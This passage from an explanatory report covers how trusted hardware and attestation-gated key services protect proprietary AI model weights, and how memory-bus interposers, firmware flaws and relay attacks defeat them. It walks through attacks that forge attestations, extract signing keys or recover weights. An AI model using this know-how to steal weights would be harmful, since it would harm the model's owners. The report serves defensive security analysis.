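GuardAIn hides the weights but not the model's structure, which the main processor needs to prepare the jobs. Dhar and colleagues also don't try to defend against side-channel attacks. Their prototype serves one user at a time on one NPU, so the model has to fit in that NPU's 32 GB of memory. A larger model would need several NPUs that encrypt everything they exchange. The links between Ascend NPUs carry 60 GB per second, about ten times as much as the prototype can encrypt, so Dhar and colleagues expect this to require dedicated encryption hardware.

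## How does trusted hardware obtain the key to a model?

The owner of an encrypted model usually stores its key with a key management service, which releases the key only after checking an attestation, as in the Nitro Enclave example. If the service gives the key to the wrong program, the model can leak even if the memory encryption works perfectly.

### One launch, step by step

Suppose Bob has trained a large medical model, and a hospital wants to run it on its own server so that patients' records stay in the building. Alice, who has full administrative rights over the server, wants to steal the weights. The launch below combines Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of its reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' machines.

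1. Bob encrypts the weights with a data key. The key service wraps (encrypts) the data key with a second key that never leaves the service. Bob also builds the system image for the confidential virtual machine and enters its measurement in the service's release policy.
2. The hospital copies the encrypted weights and the image to its server, switches the processor and GPUs to confidential mode, and starts the virtual machine.
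3. The service sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. A program in the virtual machine generates a one-time pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key stays in protected memory. The processor signs an attestation that covers the measurement, the nonce and the public key, and the GPUs sign evidence about themselves.
5. The service compares all this with Bob's policy.
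6. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine opens the message with its private key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted connection.

All of these messages pass through a machine that Alice controls, so she can read, change or repeat any of them.

| What Alice tries | Why it fails |
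|---|---|
| Copying the encrypted weights from the disk | She doesn't have the data key |
| Adding code to the image that saves the weights | The measurement changes, and Bob's policy doesn't list the new one |
| Leaving a GPU outside confidential mode | The GPU's evidence shows its mode |
| Starting the server with old firmware that has a known flaw | The attestation includes the firmware version |
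| Sending an attestation that she recorded last week | It contains last week's nonce |
| Signing an attestation with a key of her own | The signature doesn't lead back to the chip's maker |
| Replacing the one-time public key with hers | The processor's signature doesn't cover her key |
| Recording the service's reply | Only the private key in protected memory opens it |

The public key and the nonce need to be part of the signed statement. An attestation has a short field that the program inside the TEE can fill with data of its choice, and the program can put a hash there:

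field = H(nonce ‖ public key)

If Alice substitutes her own public key, the hash no longer matches the field. She could have the processor sign a new attestation for her own program, but that program would have a different measurement.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists cases in which an operator should check that the virtual machine receives no key. In these tests, the operator starts an unapproved image, changes the number of virtual processors, or leaves a GPU in the wrong mode. The same strictness can keep an honest hospital from starting the model, because the launch also fails if the key service is down or the reference data for checking the attestation has expired.

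A TPM can also tie a key to known software, but it does so on the customer's own machine. With a key service that runs elsewhere, Bob can change the conditions for releasing the key after he has delivered the model.

### Where should the key service run?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key management service, which may already be able to check the provider's attestations. But the provider runs that service and could use the key itself. Anyone who takes over the owner's account with the provider can also use the key.

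Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate this with a stolen AWS administrator account. Suppose Bob keeps the encrypted weights and the wrapping key in the same account, and his policy releases the data key only to an enclave with the right measurement. Alice tricks one of his administrators into revealing a password, and then proceeds as follows:

1. She finds the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key in Bob's online storage.
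2. She looks up which key in the key service wraps the data key.
3. She edits that key's policy so that her stolen account may use it without an attestation.
4. She asks the service to unwrap the data key, and decrypts the weights on her own computer.

The attestation rule protected the model only as long as nobody hostile could edit it, so Alice did not need to forge an attestation or break into a TEE. Bob can reduce the risk by letting very few people change the policy and by keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to start. He should also log every use of the key, although a log only reveals the theft afterwards.

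Bob could instead run the key service on his own machine, so that an intruder in his cloud account can no longer edit the policy. The risk then moves to Bob's machine, where an intruder could still edit the policy, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this setup eliminates the risk. Bob also has to build a service that protects its keys, communicates securely over the internet and checks attestations correctly. A small error in that check could release the key to a malicious image.

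The remaining option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key is generated there and never leaves. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. But some TEEs, such as Nitro Enclaves, lose everything when they stop, so one TEE would have to stay on permanently and hold the key in its encrypted memory. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend destroying any plaintext copy left over from training. If Bob kept the key only inside a TEE and destroyed the plaintext, a power failure could leave him with a model that nobody can decrypt, unless several TEEs shared the key.

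NVIDIA's architecture doesn't fit neatly into any of these options, because Bob places his keys and policy in a key service on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against this kind of arrangement. If someone other than the owner controls the service and only software enforces the policy, they can technically decrypt the weights.

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's provider defines the conditions for releasing the key, and the people who run the key service do not, by default, administer the server. The document lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not cover. If Alice's colleagues at the hospital run the key service, Bob has to trust the hospital again. A hardware security module would not prevent this, because it unwraps the data key for anyone the policy allows.

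### Who checks the program that receives the key?

An attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so somebody has to check the program itself. Bob wants to be sure it never writes out the weights, and the hospital wants to be sure it never sends out patients' records.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to read the program's source code. Bob gives up little by allowing this if the program is a general loader that receives, decrypts and runs a model. The loader must not contain secrets anyway, because its image is usually unencrypted and anyone can take it apart. One loader can serve many models, so the parties don't need to audit it again for each one.

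Reading the source is not enough, because the hospital receives a finished image. Whoever built the image could have added something that is not in the source. A reproducible build solves this problem by producing exactly the same bytes every time:

1. Bob publishes the source code and the finished image.
2. The hospital builds the image again from the source.
3. Both compute the measurement. If the two values are equal, the published image came from the published source.
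4. At each launch, the attestation shows whether the server is running that image.

Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling its files and packaging the image. If a tool writes the current time into one file, the measurements differ. Where a reproducible build is impossible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, or they can use an image that a third party has built and others have checked.

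The build machine is an attractive target because malicious code planted there ends up inside the TEE with the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk on SGX in which the speakers showed that a build process downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. An independent rebuild would expose such tampering only if it used clean tools.

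NVIDIA's architecture requires less. It relies on signed and measured images, with source review and reproducible builds as extras for deployments that need high assurance. The model's provider builds the image, so Bob doesn't have to worry that the hospital has added a way to copy the weights. The hospital has less assurance, since NVIDIA does not claim to protect it from a malicious image supplied by the provider.

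Bob still depends on code that other people wrote. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the inference server, the GPU libraries and the attestation software, and remote login is turned off. As in a Nitro Enclave, a bug in any of this software could expose the weights.

### An old version can still get the key

Suppose version 1 of Bob's image has a bug that lets an attacker take over the inference server with a specially written prompt. Bob fixes the bug in version 2 and adds the new measurement to his policy, but forgets to remove the old one. Alice, who has kept a copy of version 1, starts it on a genuine, up-to-date server. The key service releases the data key because version 1's measurement is still in the policy. Alice then uses the prompt to take over the inference server and read the weights.

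Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. To prevent it, Bob has to withdraw version 1's access as soon as he learns of the flaw. The same applies to old firmware in the processor and the GPU.

Operators have reason to keep old versions, because an update may not work. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells them to record new measurements after each change and "preserve rollback values". Keeping the old values in an archive is harmless, but if they stay in the active policy after someone has found a serious bug, Alice can use them.

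Withdrawal also doesn't protect weights whose key has already leaked. If Alice obtained the data key through version 1, she can decrypt every copy of the weights that Bob encrypted with it. A new data key protects only the models he delivers afterwards. Withdrawal may not stop a server that is already running, either. In NVIDIA's test, the provider disables the key and the next start fails. A virtual machine that already holds the decrypted weights might keep running for months if nobody restarts it, unless it has to renew its permission.

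### A common format for release conditions

Bob's customers may use different servers, clouds and key services. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, published the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 to let a model's builder state the release conditions in one open format. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes placing these conditions beside the model and checking them before anyone sends the model a request.

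Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange similar to Bob's launch. The workload requests a single-use challenge, and its attestation binds together the challenge, the measurement and a key for the reply. The key service checks the certificates, including whether any have been revoked, and encrypts the data key for that launch only. The builder can withdraw access later.

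The standard comes with 91 tests that check whether software follows its written rules. The tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the key service and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing the tests therefore shows the software rejects a wrong measurement, but not that a given server protects anything.

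OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two clouds. This is better evidence that the method works with real attestations. Two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which supports the claim that others can reproduce the kit. Builders would still have to show that independent builds of the image that handles their weights also match.

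No test of this kind can detect that someone has extracted an attestation key from a chip, because signatures made with the stolen key are as valid as the chip's own. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers to the research on physical attacks.

### Protecting weights or protecting prompts?

The same hardware can hide a model from the customer who runs it, or a customer's prompts from the company that owns the model. Product names often don't make clear which of these is hidden. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, offers an encrypted version of its Model Vault. Cohere's *Security Model* promises secrecy for prompts and responses, although the product's name suggests that it protects models.

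Cohere's Model Vault runs in a confidential virtual machine with an attested NVIDIA GPU. The customer's software checks an attestation and then encrypts each request with a key that the TEE generated, so neither the cloud provider nor Cohere's staff can read it. Cohere supplies the model and operates the service, so the design is mainly meant to protect customers from Cohere. The hardware should also make it harder for the cloud provider to copy the weights from memory, but Cohere does not promise this. Cohere makes its own code open and reproducible, but some firmware from the hardware makers and cloud platforms cannot be inspected.

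Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which most of the software that serves its Claude models never handles plaintext weights. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts them and sends them to the accelerator. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the system and accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them. A key server releases the keys after checking measurements from a TPM.

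This design would protect the weights from an intruder who had taken over most of Anthropic's serving software, but it would protect them less from the cloud provider. In June 2025, Anthropic said that sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not yet well established, and that it would meanwhile rely on its providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The design therefore did not meet RAND's demand for protection against physical attacks. Anthropic called it early work.

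Google rents confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs to its cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, these machines can't be used in clusters that spread one job over several machines, so a customer's model has to fit on one machine. This restriction on rented machines doesn't show how Google protects the weights of its own Gemini models.

NVIDIA's architecture is the most detailed public plan for putting someone else's proprietary model on a customer's machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses key and attestation services from the security company Fortanix. NVIDIA validated it on Dell servers with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs in one server have about 760 GiB of memory in total:

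760 × 1.074 GB ≈ 816 GB.

That is enough for a model with several hundred billion one-byte weights, plus working space. Setting up such a server still takes care, because the standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, lack the full support a host needs for AMD's or Intel's confidential virtual machines. Version 25.10 has it for both.

Two smaller projects also aim to protect model weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the Tinfoil community on delivering models as encrypted container images, the standard packages for cloud software. The model's provider checks the TEE before releasing the key, and users check it before sending data. Corvex (2026), which rents out GPUs, announced a product that lets the model's builder keep control of the keys. Its press release describes the GPU memory as hardware-encrypted,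 but NVIDIA's documents do not support this for the H100 or B200.

| Design | Hides weights from | Hides prompts from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's architecture | The customer | The model's owner | Reference design, validated on one type of server |
| Weight Custody Manifest | The customer | Not its purpose | Developer preview |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Not promised | Cohere and the cloud provider | Hosted service |
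| Anthropic's trusted loader | Intruders in the serving software | The same intruders | Early work in June 2025 |
| Red Hat and Tinfoil | The server's operator | The server's operator | Research, not a supported product |
| Corvex | The server's operator | Not the main purpose | Early availability in March 2026 |

### Connections that reach the wrong machine

A hospital employee who sends a prompt to a protected model needs to know that the connection ends inside the right TEE. Ordinary secure web connections use TLS, in which the server shows a certificate that ties its key to a name, such as the hospital's. Attested TLS adds an attestation, so the client can also check the server's software.

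*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) uses formal analysis, a mathematical way of searching a protocol for attacks, to examine attested TLS. It identifies a flaw in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft internet standard, both of which send the attestation in place of the usual certificate. The client can verify that it has reached a TEE with the right software, but not whose machine it is.

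An attacker can exploit this by diverting the connection to another machine. According to IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft on the security of attestation, the attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world. With that key, the attacker can claim that the machine is running the approved software, and then read whatever the client sends. In February 2025, Sardar told the TLS working group that the draft standard failed to authenticate the server even if every attestation was perfect.

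In a relay attack, the attacker connects to a genuine TEE, obtains its attestation and presents it to the client as the attacker's own. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. The article treats relaying and diversion as one problem, although a relay uses a genuine machine's attestation and a diversion sends the client to a different machine.

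Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists four systems that the researchers found vulnerable to relay attacks: its own platform, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

Bob's data key is less exposed than the hospital's prompts. The key service encrypts the data key with the one-time public key in the attestation, so if Alice relays a genuine attestation, only the genuine TEE can decrypt the reply. But if she has extracted the attestation key of an approved type of chip, she can sign an attestation that contains her own public key and decrypt the data key the service sends her, even if the connection is secured.

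### Proposed repairs

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TLSLatch, a system to protect against relayed attestations. In the current version of TLS, the server contributes a one-time value to each connection and keeps a matching secret. TLSLatch attests that this value came from inside the protected virtual machine, and it holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. An attacker who relays the attestation lacks the secret, so they cannot read the connection. TLSLatch requires no changes to applications or certificates.

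Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, blames the way programs tie attestations to connections, not the hardware. He recommends checking the attestation before giving the TEE its secrets, much as Bob's key service does. His employer, Anjuna, sells software that works this way. His diagnosis fits relaying, but a stolen hardware key would defeat his method too.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) tries to prevent both attacks by proving which organisation owns the machine. It argues that diverting a connection does harm only if it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically, and that a relay against a well-designed connection requires a secret that can be stolen from the genuine TEE only with physical access. If this is right, a client that accepts only machines in a trustworthy company's guarded data centre is safe from both attacks.

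This suits a patient or a company that sends prompts to a large cloud provider. It doesn't solve Bob's problem, because the hospital owns the server and Alice can open it.

According to a later version of the IETF draft, diversion results from attestations that lack a unique hardware identifier. With such an identifier, Bob could approve a particular server in the hospital instead of every server of the same type. An attestation key extracted from a machine elsewhere would then be useless for obtaining his model, though Alice could still try to extract the key from the approved server.

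The standards are still in progress. Sardar (2026) reports that the IETF, the body that develops internet protocols, has set up a working group named SEAT for attested connections. SEAT is the IETF's first working group with formal analysis in its charter.

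## How have the server protections been broken, and what do the makers reply?

A key management service accepts any attestation that traces back to a genuine chip. Since 2025, several teams of researchers have obtained such attestations for software of their choosing, in one case with a circuit board whose parts cost $159. Other teams have read the memory of protected virtual machines using software alone. Most of these attacks yield a key or a false attestation, either of which can be enough to get a model's weights.

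### Two attacks on older servers

The cheapest physical attacks place an interposer between the processor and a memory module. Two appeared in autumn 2025, and both worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory.

WireTap only listened to the traffic. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack used hardware that cost under $1,000 and extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes. With that key, the researchers joined the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received the secret seed that its members share.

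Battering RAM used a $50 interposer that changed the traffic. The interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, the researchers copied an enclave's ciphertext into an enclave of their own. The processor decrypted it because all SGX enclaves on a server share one memory key. On SEV-SNP, they replayed the encrypted measurement of a genuine virtual machine while a modified one was starting, so the modified one passed attestation.

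Keysight wrote on 22 October 2025 that neither attack directly applied to TDX or to the newer DDR5 memory. Six days later, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which works on both.

### How TEE.fail extracts a key

TEE.fail also only observes memory traffic, without altering it. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. They tested servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. The attacker also needs full control of the operating system, because the equipment can watch only one memory channel and the operating system has to place the targeted data there and pause the enclave at the right moments.

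Their main target was an Intel-written enclave whose key certifies all the other attestation keys on the machine. To sign something, the enclave picks a random one-time number k and does a long calculation with it. It processes k a few bits at a time, using each group to pick an entry from a table. The choice of entries is secret, although the table itself is public.

Because server memory encryption is deterministic, an attacker can build a dictionary of entries and ciphertexts. In a much reduced example with invented ciphertexts, the program takes k two bits at a time:

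| Bits of k | Table entry | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 7a |
| 01 | 1 | c3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1e |
| 11 | 3 | 90 |

If the interposer records 1e, c3 and 90, then k is 10 01 11 in binary, or 39. The one-time number gives away the private key d, because the signature s depends on both:

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Here h is the hash of the signed message and r is another part of the signature. Real signatures use remainders after division by a very large number, but ordinary arithmetic shows the idea. If h = 6, r = 3 and s = 1, then

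d = (s × k − h) ÷ r = (39 − 6) ÷ 3 = 11.

Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature to get the key. The machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted. With the key, they could sign an SGX or TDX attestation with any contents they liked. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article on the attack, reports that such an attestation can come from a computer with another company's processor.

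AMD's ciphertext hiding works only against the hypervisor, so it did not stop the interposer. On a Zen 5 processor, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was "constant-time", meaning it performs the same steps and reads the same addresses whatever the key is. This is the usual defence against cache attacks, but it did not help here because the attacker compares encrypted values, not addresses.

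### Why one forged attestation can release a whole model

In the hospital example, Alice could not forge an attestation because she had no key that led back to the chip's maker. Once she has such a key, the launch goes like this:

1. Alice asks the key service for a nonce.
2. She writes a report that contains the measurement of Bob's approved image, the nonce and a public key of her own, and signs it.
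3. The service finds that everything matches Bob's policy. It encrypts the data key with Alice's public key and sends it.
4. Alice decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer.

The data key opens the encrypted file she already has, so she doesn't need to break into the protected virtual machine or copy its memory. The request looks like any other launch to Bob's service.

Bob's policy also requires evidence from the GPUs. Chuang and colleagues got past this check without extracting a key from a GPU. NVIDIA's attestation does not identify which virtual machine a GPU is working for, so they passed off a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They then ran a language model's interface without any TEE, while its users would have seen a valid NVIDIA attestation. The demonstration put users' prompts at risk, but the same method would also help someone trying to obtain the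 weights.

Better protection for Intel's signing enclave would not be enough. On Secret Network, the team ignored the attestation key and used the interposer to read a private key directly from the project's own enclave, which gave them the master key for the whole network. Bob's virtual machine also uses a private key, to open the reply from the key service, so the same method might work against it.

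### DDRop makes memory writes disappear

TEE.fail reads the traffic but cannot change it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change DDR5 traffic by making the memory ignore a write. An interposer causes an error so that the memory module discards the write, and the interposer then blocks the message that would report the error. The old data stays in place, and the processor accepts it because server memory encryption does not guarantee freshness.

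The $159 for parts excludes labour and development. Someone can install the board in minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. Once the board is installed, the attacker does the rest in software, but needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the server.

On TDX, the researchers attacked the page tables. When the TDX Module, Intel's trusted program, creates a new table for a virtual machine, it first fills the table with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps its old ciphertext, which the attacker can prepare so that it decrypts into entries of their choice. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

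To read a victim's memory, the team switched on the victim's debug mode. The setting is encrypted with the victim's key, which the team did not have, so whatever they wrote there decrypted to random bits, and each attempt had a 50 percent chance of turning debug mode on. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory in plaintext using TDX's own debugging functions. Afterwards, the researchers restored the original ciphertext, and the victim kept running with an unchanged attestation.

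An attacker can reliably forge an attestation by starting a virtual machine that contains a backdoor and overwriting its measurement with that of a trusted image. The TDX Module then signs a report with the false measurement. This is a serious problem for Bob, because Alice could obtain the data key without extracting any signing key, and the report would come from the server that Bob approved.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited.

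### Attacks that need only software

AMD's protection has been more vulnerable to attacks that don't require opening the server. Two attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and SKYFALL, became public in November 2026.

Mior targets the table in which SEV-SNP records the owner of each page of memory. The AMD Secure Processor fills in this table while the server starts. A team at ETH Zurich redirected those writes to a graphics card under their control (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). They used a card because they believe the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them, and a card can return the expected values. The server started without errors, but part of the real table remained uninitialised.

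The hypervisor could then change the table's protections, turn on debugging for a protected virtual machine, and read and alter its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team also copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose attestations then described the harmless image. Both tests succeeded with AMD's ciphertext hiding turned on.

Mior needs a modified BIOS and a graphics card or similar device, which servers for AI models usually have. The researchers point out that the BIOS is untrusted in AMD's own threat model, so SEV-SNP is supposed to stop this attack.

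The same table had already failed in an attack from April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious BIOS skipped the step that locks the server's memory routing. The Secure Processor's writes were then lost, and the attackers could read memory and forge attestations. AMD released firmware updates, but these do not fix the separate flaw that Mior exploits.

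The SKYFALL attack, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of an item's address to guess where the item is in the cache, then checks the full address. The researchers' page, *SKYFALL*, explains that an attacker can pick a different address with the same hash as the address of protected data. The processor then briefly uses the protected data by mistake, and the attacker infers its value from timing.

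The hypervisor first makes a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of its saved state in the cache. Researchers used this to recover a virtual machine's register contents, including a disk-encryption key. They had modified the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead run the victim virtual machine one step at a time until the key appeared. A key for a model's weights would pass through the registers in the same way.

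The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a third weakness. The hypervisor can use a hidden control setting to shift a virtual machine's stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its temporary data, so the program uses the wrong data. The researchers recovered an RSA private key from one faulty signature and ran their own code with kernel privileges inside the virtual machine. Code with those privileges could read the decrypted weights.

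| Attack | Control the attacker needs | Processors | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Tested on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected | Firmware dated 12 August 2026; further firmware for server makers planned for December |
| SKYFALL | Hypervisor | Tested on EPYC server processors | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; further firmware for server makers planned for November |
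| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Tested on Zen 5 | Firmware updates for Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, on a core that it shares with the victim | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode in July and October 2025 |

These fixes reach a server only after its maker has released a BIOS update and its owner has installed it. The hospital might be slow to install the update, and Alice has a reason not to install it at all. Bob's key service can refuse servers with old firmware, because the attestation includes the firmware version.

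This check fails if someone has the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors. The attack runs the attacker's code on the Secure Processor, then reads the secret from the chip's fuses, where AMD stores it permanently. Each firmware version has its own signing key derived from the secret, so an attacker who has the secret should be able to sign as a fully updated machine.

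Intel's TDX has software weaknesses too. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred data from cache activity and timing. Intel says programmers can prevent this by writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

### Attacks on the weights themselves

None of the demonstrations so far copied a neural network. Two other studies tried to obtain weights from inside a TEE, and neither needed a key.

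*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) exploits patterns in encrypted memory. The ciphertexts of a model's weights reveal little, but its intermediate results change constantly and depend on the weights. A host that can see the ciphertexts of these results can tell when a value returns to the same address. *HyperTheft* feeds such patterns into a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another.

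The team generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77 to 97 percent accuracy on test data. The attack worked with several versions of PyTorch and with models compiled into stand-alone programs. The attacker did not need to know the model's structure or have data that the model accepts. The generated weights do the same job as the originals but have different values. A later paper, *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used the same kind of leak to recover users' inputs to a model.

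HyperTheft works only if the attacker can see the ciphertexts. AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading them. An attacker with an interposer could still do so, though equipment like that of Chuang and colleagues would show only the traffic on one memory channel. The method also seems poorly suited to large language models, because the hypernetwork would have to produce billions of weights from indirect traces, and if the model runs on a GPU, most of its intermediate results never enter the server's main memory.

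*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) also recovered weights from SGX enclaves, by detecting which code they ran to calculate activation functions. These are the small steps between a network's multiplications, such as ReLU. Many AI programs calculate them with standard mathematical libraries, which may run different code for large and small numbers. The operating system can tell which code ran because it can see which pages of memory an enclave uses.

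Suppose a part of the network multiplies the input by a secret weight w, and the library switches to different code when the result reaches 10. An attacker who can choose the inputs raises them slowly and sees the switch at 4. Then

w = 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5.

Encryption libraries have long avoided such leaks, but AI libraries have received much less attention. Rewriting the AI libraries' functions so that they always use memory in the same way would prevent the leaks. This is ordinary programming work, unlike changing the memory encryption.

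Attacks on keys and attestations are far more useful to a thief who wants a large model, because they reveal the exact weights and do not get harder as the model gets larger.

### Are physical attacks the makers' problem?

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposers work. They say that their products were never meant to stop them.

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that it had stated the limits of its server encryption against physical attackers in 2021, and that it did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. It kept this position in its reply to Chuang and colleagues. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It gives the same answer to a related attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies repeated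 the argument after DDRop.

The researchers reply that customers buy this technology for the situation that the makers exclude. Chuang and colleagues argue that server TEEs rely on the operator to guard the machine, yet many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. On some blockchain networks, anyone may add a machine from anywhere if its attestation is valid. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) likewise describes TEEs as a way to separate the company that runs a chip from the people who control the data on it.

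De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a technician or contractor may have access to a data centre's racks, someone may tamper with a memory module during delivery, and a government may compel access. An attacker using DDRop needs physical access only once, for a short time.

The makers did state the limits in advance, but their position was easier to accept when people believed that attacking the memory wires required $170,000 of equipment. It also leaves "the operator" ambiguous, because SEV-SNP and TDX are designed to resist an operator who controls the software but not one who can open the server. In a large cloud company these may be different people, separated by guards and cameras, but in the hospital Alice can be both.

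The exclusion also means that the processors do not meet RAND's demand for protection against physical attacks.

Makers sometimes respond to attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack that requires physical access, and the company released updates for it in December 2025 as an additional precaution. That flaw was in firmware, whereas Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in processors it has already sold.

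### Technical remedies

The start-up check for aliasing, which Intel says covers a set of known-good configurations, stops none of these attacks. Battering RAM redirects addresses only after the check ends, and TEE.fail and DDRop do not use aliasing.

Intel also recommends its optional cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. The mode helps against redirected or altered data, but not against an attacker who compares ciphertexts or replays old data. It prevents a DDRop attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine.

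| Attack | Check at start-up | Cryptographic integrity | Counters and a tree, as in early SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Does not help | Helps | Should stop it |
| TEE.fail | Does not help | Does not help | Should stop it |
| DDRop, reading another virtual machine | Does not help | Stops it | Should stop it |
| DDRop, forging an attestation | Does not help | Does not help | Should stop it |

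Bob should still require the integrity mode, since it slows computation only slightly. But the mode does not prevent forged attestations, and Alice needs only one of those to get his key.

The last column describes the actual fix, which Intel gave up so that it could protect much more memory. Chuang and colleagues call for research into encryption that can protect that much memory and still provide the fix's guarantees, and they expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued the older, more resistant SGX partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for better hardware was not realistic in 2026.

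### Knowing where the machine is

The other remedies accept that the hardware is vulnerable and try to keep attackers away from it.

The owner of a model can keep a list of approved processors and refuse all others, even if their attestations are valid. Intel supports this by letting platform owners show which certificates belong to their machines. WireTap similarly recommends that networks stop admitting machines from arbitrary people. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to introduce such lists.

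A list of approved machines makes a key stolen from any other machine useless. But the protection depends on approving the right machines, and a processor's identity does not show whether it is in a guarded building or a garage.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes to supply this missing fact through proof of location, which is evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. If the proof holds, the operator guards the hardware, as Intel and AMD assumed in their designs. The customer then has to trust the operator's guards and staff. This is weaker protection than the technology seemed to offer, but that trust may be reasonable for a large cloud provider.

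Neither remedy keeps Alice away from the hospital's server. Bob could seal the server's case, add cameras or send his own technician to inspect the memory modules. He could instead move the model to a data centre that neither he nor the hospital controls, but then the patients' records would have to leave the building.
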